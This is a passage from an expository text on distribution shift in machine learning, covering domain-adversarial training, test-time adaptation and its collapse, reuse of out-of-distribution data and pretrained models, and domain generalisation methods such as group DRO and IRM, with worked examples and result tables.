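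Training adjusts each classifier to reduce its own errors, and adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the label classifier's errors while increasing the domain classifier's. This takes one change to ordinary training, called gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the extractor. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as a zero-sum game between two networks. If training goes well, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and the features have nearly the same distribution in both domains.

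This can work well. In tests reported in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), gradient reversal cut the error on artificially damaged photos from 40.8% to 18.3%. But λ now refers to predictors that see only the features, so it depends on g, and training can raise it without anyone noticing.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is correct for both, so λ is 0. If the extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and align perfectly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the features in the source and the lower half in the target. Any predictor is therefore wrong at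 each feature value in either the source or the target, but not both, so λ is 1 and a predictor with no source errors is wrong on the whole target.

The extractor could have mapped each target input x to 2 − x instead. The features would again match perfectly, label 1 would belong to the upper half in both domains, and the target error would be 0%. Both extractors score perfectly on everything DANN measures, so the training objective does not favour the right one.

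Changes in label frequency create another problem. If the features have the same distribution in the source and the target, any predictor based on them predicts label 1 equally often in both. Suppose that 50% of source examples and 80% of target examples have label 1. A predictor with no source errors predicts label 1 for 50% of the source, and therefore for 50% of the target, so it must be wrong on at least 30% of the target. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind on the sum of the source and target errors.

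Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, likewise warn that reducing two terms of the bound can increase the third without limit, and they propose relaxing the requirement that the distributions match. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also gives a small example in which the training objective is minimized but the target error is arbitrarily bad. When label frequencies have changed, one remedy is to estimate the new frequencies first, much as in the confusion-matrix method, and then align the target with a source reweighted to match them. This does not prevent a swap of classes like the one above.

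### Limits that apply to any algorithm

A cleverer algorithm cannot always avoid these failures. By the bound above, a predictor that does well on the source also has low target error if the divergence and λ are both small. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that if either condition fails, no algorithm can guarantee low target error without target labels, even if the other condition and covariate shift both hold.

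One of their constructions alternates source and target points along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. The predictors in H are thresholds, which give label 1 to everything left of some point and label 0 to the rest. With 1,000 points of each kind, any interval contains nearly equal shares of the source and target points, so the half-divergence is only 0.001. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both sets and so none has two labels. Yet any threshold that makes no source errors misclassifies at least 99.9% of the target points.

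No real data set looks like this, but the example shows how little the covariate shift assumption constrains the labels when inputs are high-dimensional. Two hospitals will never record exactly the same scan, so the assumption allows almost any pair of labellings. In practice, people who rely on covariate shift also assume that similar scans tend to have the same diagnosis, and adaptation depends heavily on this second assumption.

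The other case has a small λ but a large divergence. Suppose the source contains only young patients and the target only old ones, and two rules agree on every young patient and disagree on every old one. One rule makes no errors on either group, but both rules fit the source labels equally well.

Reweighting also has limits. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues studied choosing the weights to make the source inputs resemble the target inputs as closely as possible. They describe pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, but where this method greatly improves the predictor in one problem and badly damages it in the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of them can be unlabelled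 target examples, and the number of labelled ones can stay as low as in ordinary learning.

### Adapting at test time

Importance weighting and DANN need the source data, which a hospital that buys a finished model may not have. Test-time adaptation instead updates the model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. The best-known method, TENT (short for "test entropy") by Wang and colleagues, changes only the network's normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of the parameters.

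A normalisation layer rescales each channel, meaning one of the features that the network computes across an image. It subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

TENT discards the training values of μ and σ and computes new ones from each batch of target inputs. For example, if a new scanner makes every image darker, the means fall, and subtracting the new means removes much of the difference.

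The network then predicts the labels of the batch, and TENT computes the entropy of each prediction,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is high when the network is unsure. For probabilities of 60% and 40% it is 0.67, and for 90% and 10% it is 0.33. TENT adjusts γ and β by a small gradient step that lowers the entropy, and the new values apply from the next batch onwards. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because they had observed that more confident predictions are more often correct.

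The table gives some of their error rates. The first two columns of results are for small photos with severe artificial damage such as noise or blur, and the last is for a model trained on digits in photos of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits.

| Method | Needs source data | Damaged photos, 10 classes | Damaged photos, 100 classes | House numbers to handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
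| No adaptation | No | 40.8% | 67.2% | 18.2% |
| Gradient reversal | Yes | 18.3% | 38.9% | 15.0% |
| New μ and σ only | No | 17.3% | 42.6% | 15.7% |
| TENT | No | 14.3% | 37.3% | 10.0% |

On the damaged photos, most of the gain comes from recomputing the means and standard deviations, which involves no learning. TENT beat gradient reversal in all three columns without using any source data. On the harder shift from handwriting to house numbers, however, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that trained on source and target together reached 38.7%.

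Recomputing the statistics also assumes that each batch is a fair sample of the classes. If a camera trap sends 64 pictures of the same deer, subtracting the batch mean removes some of the information that identifies them as deer. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that accuracy fell as they sorted test images more strongly by class.

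### Collapse over long streams

TENT's objective rewards confident predictions whether or not they are correct. A network that gives every image the same label with full confidence has zero entropy, the best possible score. The early steps of adaptation still tend to help, and *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) investigated why.

They first removed from the adaptation data every image that the network already classified correctly. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing, which suggests that TENT does not work mainly by strengthening correct predictions. They propose that the gain comes from clustering. Lowering the entropy pulls the network's internal representations of the images into tighter groups, which at first stay close to where training images of the same class lie. After many more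 steps, the groups are still tight but have drifted away from those positions, and accuracy falls.

Short tests can miss this. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called CCC. Each run has 7.5 million images, and one kind of damage gradually gives way to another while the difficulty stays constant. They count a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. Their method, also called RDumb, minimises the entropy of the model's predictions but skips those that are uncertain or resemble the average of earlier ones. It resets the model to its original parameters every 1,000 steps.

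| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA (penalises large changes to important parameters) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

These are accuracies on a task with 1,000 classes. TENT ended far below the unadapted network at every level. Resetting works because adaptation is fast and the later decay is slow. The method without resets reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, so each reset loses little accuracy. The exact interval hardly mattered on separate tuning data, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

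More elaborate methods have had trouble beating this. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared several on CCC, building each on ROID, which keeps mixing the original parameters back into the adapted ones. Averaged over the three difficulty levels, ROID scored 34.3% alone, 35.1% with fixed resets, and 35.2% with ReservoirTTA, a 2025 method. In a separate test with a different type of network, REM, another 2025 method, did very well on the easy and medium levels but fell to 11.0% on the hard one, below the unadapted network's 14.8%.

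Lim and colleagues' method resets only when collapse seems near. It averages the model's outputs over a batch and measures how strongly they concentrate on a few classes. When this measure exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers closest to the output, and more layers if the excess is large. Adding it to ROID raised average accuracy to 38.8%. Most of the gain came on the hard level, where accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for fixed resets. They had tuned the method's settings on a small part of that level, which may have raised its accuracy there, but it also outperformed ROID with fixed resets on all their other data sets.

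They also found that resetting on a fixed schedule can slightly lower accuracy when the kind of damage changes at irregular intervals. Resetting raised ROID's accuracy in one set of hard runs from 9.6% to 14.0% when each kind of damage lasted for a regular period, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when the periods varied at random.

Another popular safeguard is a teacher, a second copy of the network that supplies the labels for training the first, called the student. The teacher's parameters are usually a slow average of the student's, keeping 99.9% of their old value at each step. Sójka and colleagues show that this only delays the collapse. After 1,000 steps, the original parameters still make up 37% of the teacher, but after 10,000 steps they make up less than 0.01%. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors, so its labels get worse as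 the student does. Freezing the teacher breaks this loop but slows adaptation.

On five long streams, with 64 images per batch, RDumb had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, 53.3%. The best method with a frozen teacher averaged 50.4%, the unadapted network 36.4% and TENT 17.4%. With ten images per batch, the best method with a frozen teacher averaged 48.8% and RDumb 46.2%. Four of the five streams repeat the same test sequence 20 times and the other is CCC, so these results are better evidence of how stable the methods are than of how they would cope with years of real change.

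### Unlabelled inputs in the alternating-label problem

Suppose the first block of 20 steps in the alternating-label problem is the source and the second is the target. The inputs have the same distribution in both blocks, so p_T(x)/p_S(x) is 1 for every x and importance weighting changes nothing. The label-shift correction also changes nothing, because a classifier trained on the first block predicts each label half the time in both blocks. The estimated label frequencies therefore stay at 50%, and those weights are also 1.

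DANN has nothing to align, because a domain classifier could do no better than chance even before alignment. TENT's new means and standard deviations differ from the old ones only by sampling noise, and the classifier is already confident, so there is almost no entropy left to reduce. All four methods leave the classifier unchanged, so its error in the second block is still 100%.

The Ben-David bound allows for this case. The source error and the half-divergence are both 0, but any predictor is wrong about each input in one of the two tasks, so λ is 1. No choice of features can lower it, whereas in the example of Zhao and colleagues λ was 0 until a bad choice of features raised it to 1.

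No other method could do better using only the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs. These data would be identical in a second world where the labels did not switch after step 20, so the method must treat both worlds alike. Whatever it predicts for an input is right in one world and wrong in the other, so it cannot be guaranteed to beat 50%.

The same reasoning applies to any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The learner needs other information, such as a few target labels for fine-tuning, a stream of labels for continual updating, or knowledge of when the rule changes. In this problem, one label from the second block would be enough because only two rules are possible. In many real cases, the inputs change along with the rule, as when a word acquires a new meaning and starts to appear in new contexts. The learner can then detect from unlabelled data that something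 has changed, but working out the new labels still requires an assumption about how the two changes are connected.

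## Reusing data and pretrained models from elsewhere

Developers can often get a few labels from the target. For example, a hospital that installs a new model can ask its own radiologists to diagnose a hundred scans. That is too few to train a network from scratch, so the developer will also want to use other hospitals' large labelled collections, either by adding the outside examples to the training set or by starting from a model already trained on outside data.

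### Pooling old and new examples

The simplest approach is to pool all the examples and run ERM on them. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that the target error can first fall and then rise as examples from a single OOD source make up a larger share of the training set.

Their simplest case has one numerical input and two classes. In the target, the inputs of the two classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 10. The OOD distributions have the same shape but lie 1.6 further to the right. The classifier estimates the mean of each class and places its threshold halfway between them. The best threshold is 0 for the target and 1.6 for the OOD data. With n target samples and m OOD samples in one pool, the estimated threshold has

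$$\text{bias}=\frac{1.6\,m}{n+m},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{100}{n+m}$$

Extra samples of either kind make the estimate less noisy, but OOD samples also pull it towards 1.6. The target error depends almost entirely on the threshold's mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For 100 target samples, the formulas give:

| OOD samples | Their share of the total weight | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
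|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 22% | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 67% | 1.07 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
| 200, with the best weight | 25% | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

De Silva and colleagues give 28 as the best number of OOD samples, though their formula puts the minimum nearer 24, where the curve is almost flat. Beyond about 64, pooling does worse than using the target samples alone. The effect on classification is tiny in this example because the classes overlap so much that even the best possible threshold misclassifies 30.85% of samples. The error is 30.94% with no OOD samples, 30.93% at the minimum and 30.98% with 200. The example proves that error can fall and then rise as OOD samples are added, but not that this matters in practice. The Ben-David bound, extended to mixed training data, doesn't predict this pattern and is too loose here to exclude any error rate.

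The effect was much larger with neural networks. In one test, the target task was to tell birds from cats using 100 small photos, and the OOD data were similar photos rotated by a fixed angle. Slightly rotated photos always helped. With rotations of 60° or 135°, the error fell at first, but it was higher with 2,000 rotated photos than with fewer. The same pattern appeared when the team added sketches to a small set of photos. When they added ImageNet photos to CIFAR-10 photos of the same classes, every addition helped. The initial dip in error tended to shrink or vanish as the number of target examples grew, since there was less noise to remove.

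In a harsher test, the OOD data were ships and trucks, so each of the two labels covered one target class and one OOD class. Pretraining, randomly cropping and flipping the images, and carefully tuning the training settings did not prevent the eventual rise in error.

Weighting does prevent it, if the developer knows where each example came from. Instead of pooling, the developer minimises

$$\alpha\,\hat L_T(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat L_O(h)$$

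where the two terms are the average losses on the target and OOD examples. In the Gaussian example, the best weight for 200 OOD samples is 25% instead of the 67% they get from pooling, as the last row of the table shows. With the best weight, extra OOD samples never hurt, but their value has a ceiling. Even an unlimited supply is worth only about 39 additional target samples, because averaging removes the noise in the OOD data but not the shift of 1.6. In the network tests, the best α was close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the OOD data always helped at least a little.

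De Silva and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it requires knowing which examples are OOD and having spare target labels for choosing α. The first requirement can be easy to meet, since medical records usually include a hospital and a date, although images scraped from the web may have neither. The second is harder, because any target labels used to choose α are unavailable for training.

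*Prospective Learning and Control* (De Silva, 2026) describes a way to choose the weight without spare labels, using a statistical model of how tasks differ. In one test, the method judged a person's mental workload from brain-wave recordings by combining a classifier trained on that person with the average of classifiers trained on other people. With 5% of the person's data available for training, the median gain over using only their own data was 9.3 points of balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally. With half of the data, the gain was 0.9 points.

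### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, someone trains a network on a large, broad outside data set, and the developer then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on target labels. The outside examples affect the result through the starting weights for fine-tuning. They do not enter the final loss, so they cannot outweigh the target examples as they can when the two data sets are pooled.

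As with DANN, it helps to separate the network's feature extractor from its head, the last layer, which turns the features into a prediction. The pretrained extractor may already respond to edges, textures and shapes that matter in many tasks, but the head usually has to be new because the target has its own labels. A developer can train only the head and keep the extractor frozen (linear probing) or update every parameter (full fine-tuning). *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites an example in which pretraining on unlabelled ImageNet photos raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 98%.

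Full fine-tuning usually performs best on new examples from the tuning distribution. But the data may shift again after tuning, for example when the hospital buys another scanner. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten such shifts, including one from sketches to photos and one from North American satellite images to African and European ones.

| What the developer trains | Accuracy on the tuning distribution | Accuracy after a further shift |
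|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all parameters | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Compared with training the head alone, full fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher on familiar data and 6.9 points lower on shifted data. Of the ten shifts, it scored higher only on two small ones, ImageNet-V2 and a similar remake of CIFAR-10.

A small example shows how updating good features can do damage. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The head is a single number that multiplies the feature, and it starts at 0. x₂ is 0 in all the tuning examples. Training only the head sets it to 2, which is correct for every input, including those with a non-zero x₂.

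Full fine-tuning changes the head and the feature together. With very small gradient steps, it ends with a head of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. This fits the tuning data perfectly, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But the coefficient of x₂ in the feature stays at 1, because x₂ was always 0 in the tuning data and so had no effect on the loss. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts 1.25 instead of 2. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training the head first avoids it here, because a head of 2 leaves no error for later updates to correct.

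Real networks showed some signs of the same mechanism. In one data set of animal photos, full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted images, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%. The stronger evidence is that training the head first made both changes roughly 20 times smaller and improved accuracy. Stopping full fine-tuning early was not enough. Even with the stopping point chosen using the shifted test data, its accuracy averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head. These results depend on good pretrained features. With an older and weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better on shifted data as well.

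### Low-rank adapters

Between training only the head and training everything, a developer can allow limited changes throughout the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a widely used way to do this. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. B normally starts at zero, so tuning begins from the original model. The developer can store a small adapter for each hospital and remove it to get the original model back.

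The low rank limits the number of independent directions in which each matrix can change, but not the size of the change. A large change along a few directions can still distort features, so LoRA reduces the risk without removing it. It also doesn't select the parameters that are safest to change. In *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) update only a small subset of the original parameters. They select parameters whose loss gradients are large in every training environment and similar across environments, because other changes may suit one environment at the expense of the rest. They report better results on unseen environments than earlier methods of limited tuning.

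### Averaging the original and tuned weights

A developer who has already fine-tuned the whole network can still undo part of the change. With original parameters θ₀ and tuned parameters θ₁, the averaged model is

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) applies this to models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify a photo without any tuning, which is called zero-shot classification, by checking whether the photo fits "a photo of a dog" better than "a photo of a cat". The untuned model did well under distribution shift, and the tuned one did well on the tuning distribution. Averaging their weights gave higher accuracy under shift than the tuned model had, while keeping its high accuracy on the tuning distribution. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run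 than either original.

If the two models differ only in a linear head, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs. In a deep network it is not, and the midpoint between two good networks can be a bad one. Here it worked because accuracy stayed high along the whole straight line from the original parameters to the tuned ones. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that a different tuning method may move the parameters out of the region where this holds, and averaging may then help less. (Averaging or extrapolating checkpoints from different dates is a separate technique, which aims to follow a change over time.)

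### Does web-scale pretraining solve the problem?

Networks trained on ImageNet photos do badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP does far better, perhaps because sketches and paintings are common on the web, where its training data came from. Its results therefore may not show that training on enough web data produces models that generalise to unfamiliar kinds of input, although many researchers took them as evidence of this.

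Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing such images from the training data. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, which contained about 200 million images after near-duplicates were removed. They labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection. At least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of the ImageNet training set.

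The team set the classifiers to accept images only at high confidence, with a precision of 98% on held-out examples. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on the resulting 57 million natural images. For comparison, they trained the same model on 57 million images including 13 or 16 million renditions, and on a random sample of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed natural images and renditions.

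| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Including 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Including 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The training sets were equally large, so a lack of data cannot explain the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had earlier removed only close copies of the test images and found that CLIP still did well. That check was too weak because a model can benefit from thousands of other sketches of dogs without having seen the one in the test. The new classifiers revealed that at least 6.4% of the training set from that earlier check still consisted of renditions.

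The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that larger training sets narrowed the gap. The largest collections are far bigger than that, though, and the experiment covers only one kind of shift and one type of model. It is strong evidence about where CLIP's accuracy on renditions came from, but weaker evidence about what a much larger model could learn from natural images alone.

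The same experiments show that broad data help. The model trained on natural images still recognised 17.8% of renditions, far more than guessing could achieve with so many classes. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The random sample did almost as well as the set with 13 million renditions, although clear renditions made up only an estimated 8% to 14% of it. It also contained many ambiguous images, which may have helped. A modest number of relevant examples can improve accuracy substantially when a model has already learned useful features from other data.

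In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other data sets, scoring each by how far its images and class names were from ImageNet's. The further away a data set was, the less tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76. On the most distant data sets, every method that tuned the whole network did worse than untuned CLIP. Methods that changed only a few parameters did best there, but improved on untuned CLIP by only 1% to 2%.

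They then tried to make CLIP forget what it had learned about styles such as clip art, painting and sketches. Retraining without those images would have been too expensive, so they trained the network not to distinguish images in these styles from random noise, while also training it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Average zero-shot accuracy on the 33 data sets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned images alone had lowered it to 49.7%, so the forgetting step accounts for about four points of the drop. Because this step may also damage unrelated abilities, it is a rougher test than retraining without the images.

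Fine-tuning the altered model on ImageNet alone reduced the average further, to 43.6%. Adding the 595,000 captioned images to the tuning data raised it to 49.0%. This is a large gain from a data set smaller than ImageNet, although part of it may come from refreshing knowledge that tuning would otherwise erase. Adding more variety through computer-generated images in 512 artistic styles, with descriptions of the styles, brought the average only to 49.1%. It reached 52.1% when the team also trained the network to separate style from content and gave it richer information about each style.

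Weight averaging had mixed results on the altered model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on ImageNet sketches from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) from 52.6% to 43.0%. The averaged model also used a different kind of classification head, which could explain some of the drop. Still, averaging with the original weights can only restore abilities that the original model had.

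For many applications, it hardly matters whether a pretrained model extrapolates or has seen similar data. If the web contains plenty of images like those in the target domain, the model will probably do well. The distinction matters for inputs the web does not contain, such as images from a scanner that is not yet on sale.

### Fine-tuning after each switch

The alternating-label problem shows a limit of wider coverage. Suppose pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, sign(x), so the head only has to multiply it by +1 in task 1 and by −1 in task 2. A single label is then enough to learn a new block's rule, whereas a model with no useful features might need labelled examples from both intervals.

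The model still needs that label after every switch, so it does no better than the earlier learner that reverses its rule after one contradiction. Its average error is 5% when labels arrive promptly and 45% when they arrive eight steps late. Tuning the model on each new block also overwrites the rule for the previous one, a form of the forgetting that continual learning methods are designed to prevent.

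More pretraining data would not change this. Even if the pretraining set contained thousands of blocks of both tasks, so that every input and both rules were familiar, the learner could not tell from x alone which rule applies now. Reusing old models or data does not identify the rule either. Averaging a head of +1 with a head of −1 gives 0, which makes no prediction. Pooling the 20 labels from the first block with those from the second delays the switch to the new rule until the new labels outnumber the old ones, and by then the second block is over.

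## Training on several environments to handle an unseen one

Domain generalisation means training on several environments in order to predict well in another one, without any data from it. An environment, or domain, is a group of data collected under the same conditions, such as one hospital or one year. For example, a developer has no images from a scanner that is not yet on sale, but can use labelled scans from several existing hospitals to look for patterns that hold in all of them, hoping they will also hold for the new scanner.

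The main obstacle is spurious correlation, like the one between hair colour and gender in CelebA. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photos of cows show green pasture and most photos of camels show desert, so the network can do well in training by classifying the landscape, but then it fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of cows stand on grass in photos from one country, and 90% in photos from another. This difference suggests that the background is unreliable, whereas cows have the same shape in both countries. Ordinary ERM pools and shuffles the photos, which discards this information.

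### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps the groups separate and replaces the average loss with the largest loss in any group:

$$\min_h \max_g \hat L_g(h)$$

Here $\hat L_g(h)$ is the average loss of predictor h on the training examples of group g. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. A predictor with at most 10% error in every group has at most 10% error on any mixture of them, whatever the groups' proportions.

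In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined each group by a label and a suspected shortcut. Their Waterbirds data set consists of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. On the CelebA portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. On MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

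| Data set | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped on only one of the three datasets. A large network can memorise every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce. Stopping early prevents this, so the network has to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. ERM then does poorly on the rare group, whose accuracy group DRO preserves. Average accuracy fell slightly, for example on CelebA from 94.8% with fully trained ERM to 91.8% with early-stopped group DRO.

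Group DRO requires someone to suspect the shortcut and label the groups. It also cannot remove a shortcut that works in every group. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, x₁ influences y, and y in turn influences x₂:

$$y = x_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad x_2 = y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The variance of x₁ is also σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of y gives x₂ a weight of σ²/(σ²+1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM on any mixture of the two gives a weight between these values. Group DRO gives 0.95, because the noisier environment always has the larger loss. If a faulty sensor in a new environment reports x₂ as one million, the prediction will be about 950,000. Predicting y from x₁ alone is less accurate in training, but the fault does not affect it.

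### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, is meant to find the rule based on x₁. It looks for features Φ(x) for which a single classifier w is the best one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e L_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}L_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

L_e is the risk in environment e. In the example, x₁ passes the test because its best coefficient is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for x₂ alone is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other, so x₂ fails. Unlike DANN, IRM allows the features to be more common in one environment than in another, as long as their relation to the labels is the same.

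The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means training a separate classifier for every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[L_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}L_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Φ now produces the prediction score, and w is a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. If scaling the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient with respect to w is not zero there, so the penalty is positive. λ is the penalty's weight.

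Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which they built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, while colour predicts it with 85% accuracy on average in training but only 10% in the test.

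A predictor based on colour would be about 85% confident. Lower confidence would suit the first training environment and higher confidence the second, so the predictor receives a penalty in both. A predictor based on shape should be 75% confident in both environments, so it receives no penalty.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
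| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given the images without colour. But the problem suits IRM unusually well, because it has one spurious feature whose reliability differs between the two training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles, making colour the stable feature and shape the unstable one, and IRMv1 failed most clearly in that version.

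### Conditions under which IRM fails

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to y in every environment. Another d features, which they call environmental, are normally distributed around y·μ_e, where the vector μ_e differs between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to IRM's objective.

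If the input is a linear function of the features and IRM also uses linear features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the solution with the lowest training risk generally relies on environmental features.

For example, let d = 2, with μ = (1, 3) in one environment and (3, 1) in the other, and noise of variance 1. Each environmental feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, so neither passes the IRM test alone. But their sum has mean 4y and variance 2 in both environments, so it passes. The sign of the sum gives the correct label 99.8% of the time in training. In a new environment with μ = (−2, −2), the sign gives the wrong label 99.8% of the time. With a third training environment where μ = (1, 1), the sum would fail the test, because its mean there is 2y.

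Images can differ between hospitals in far more ways than there are hospitals in a typical data set, so the condition will rarely hold in practice. In the non-linear case, IRM can fail even with more environments than features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to those of a training environment and behaves like ERM for all others. With 1,000 environmental features, one version differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than one in a trillion training inputs, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and its error can exceed 97% if the environmental correlations there are reversed strongly enough.

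This proves that the objective allows such a predictor, though training might never find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several of IRM's successors, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of domain generalisation methods, but their inventors had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine of them under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, using a testbed called DomainBed. DomainBed has seven image data sets, including Colored MNIST, animals photographed by camera traps in different places, and objects shown as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings and repeated the entire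 study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

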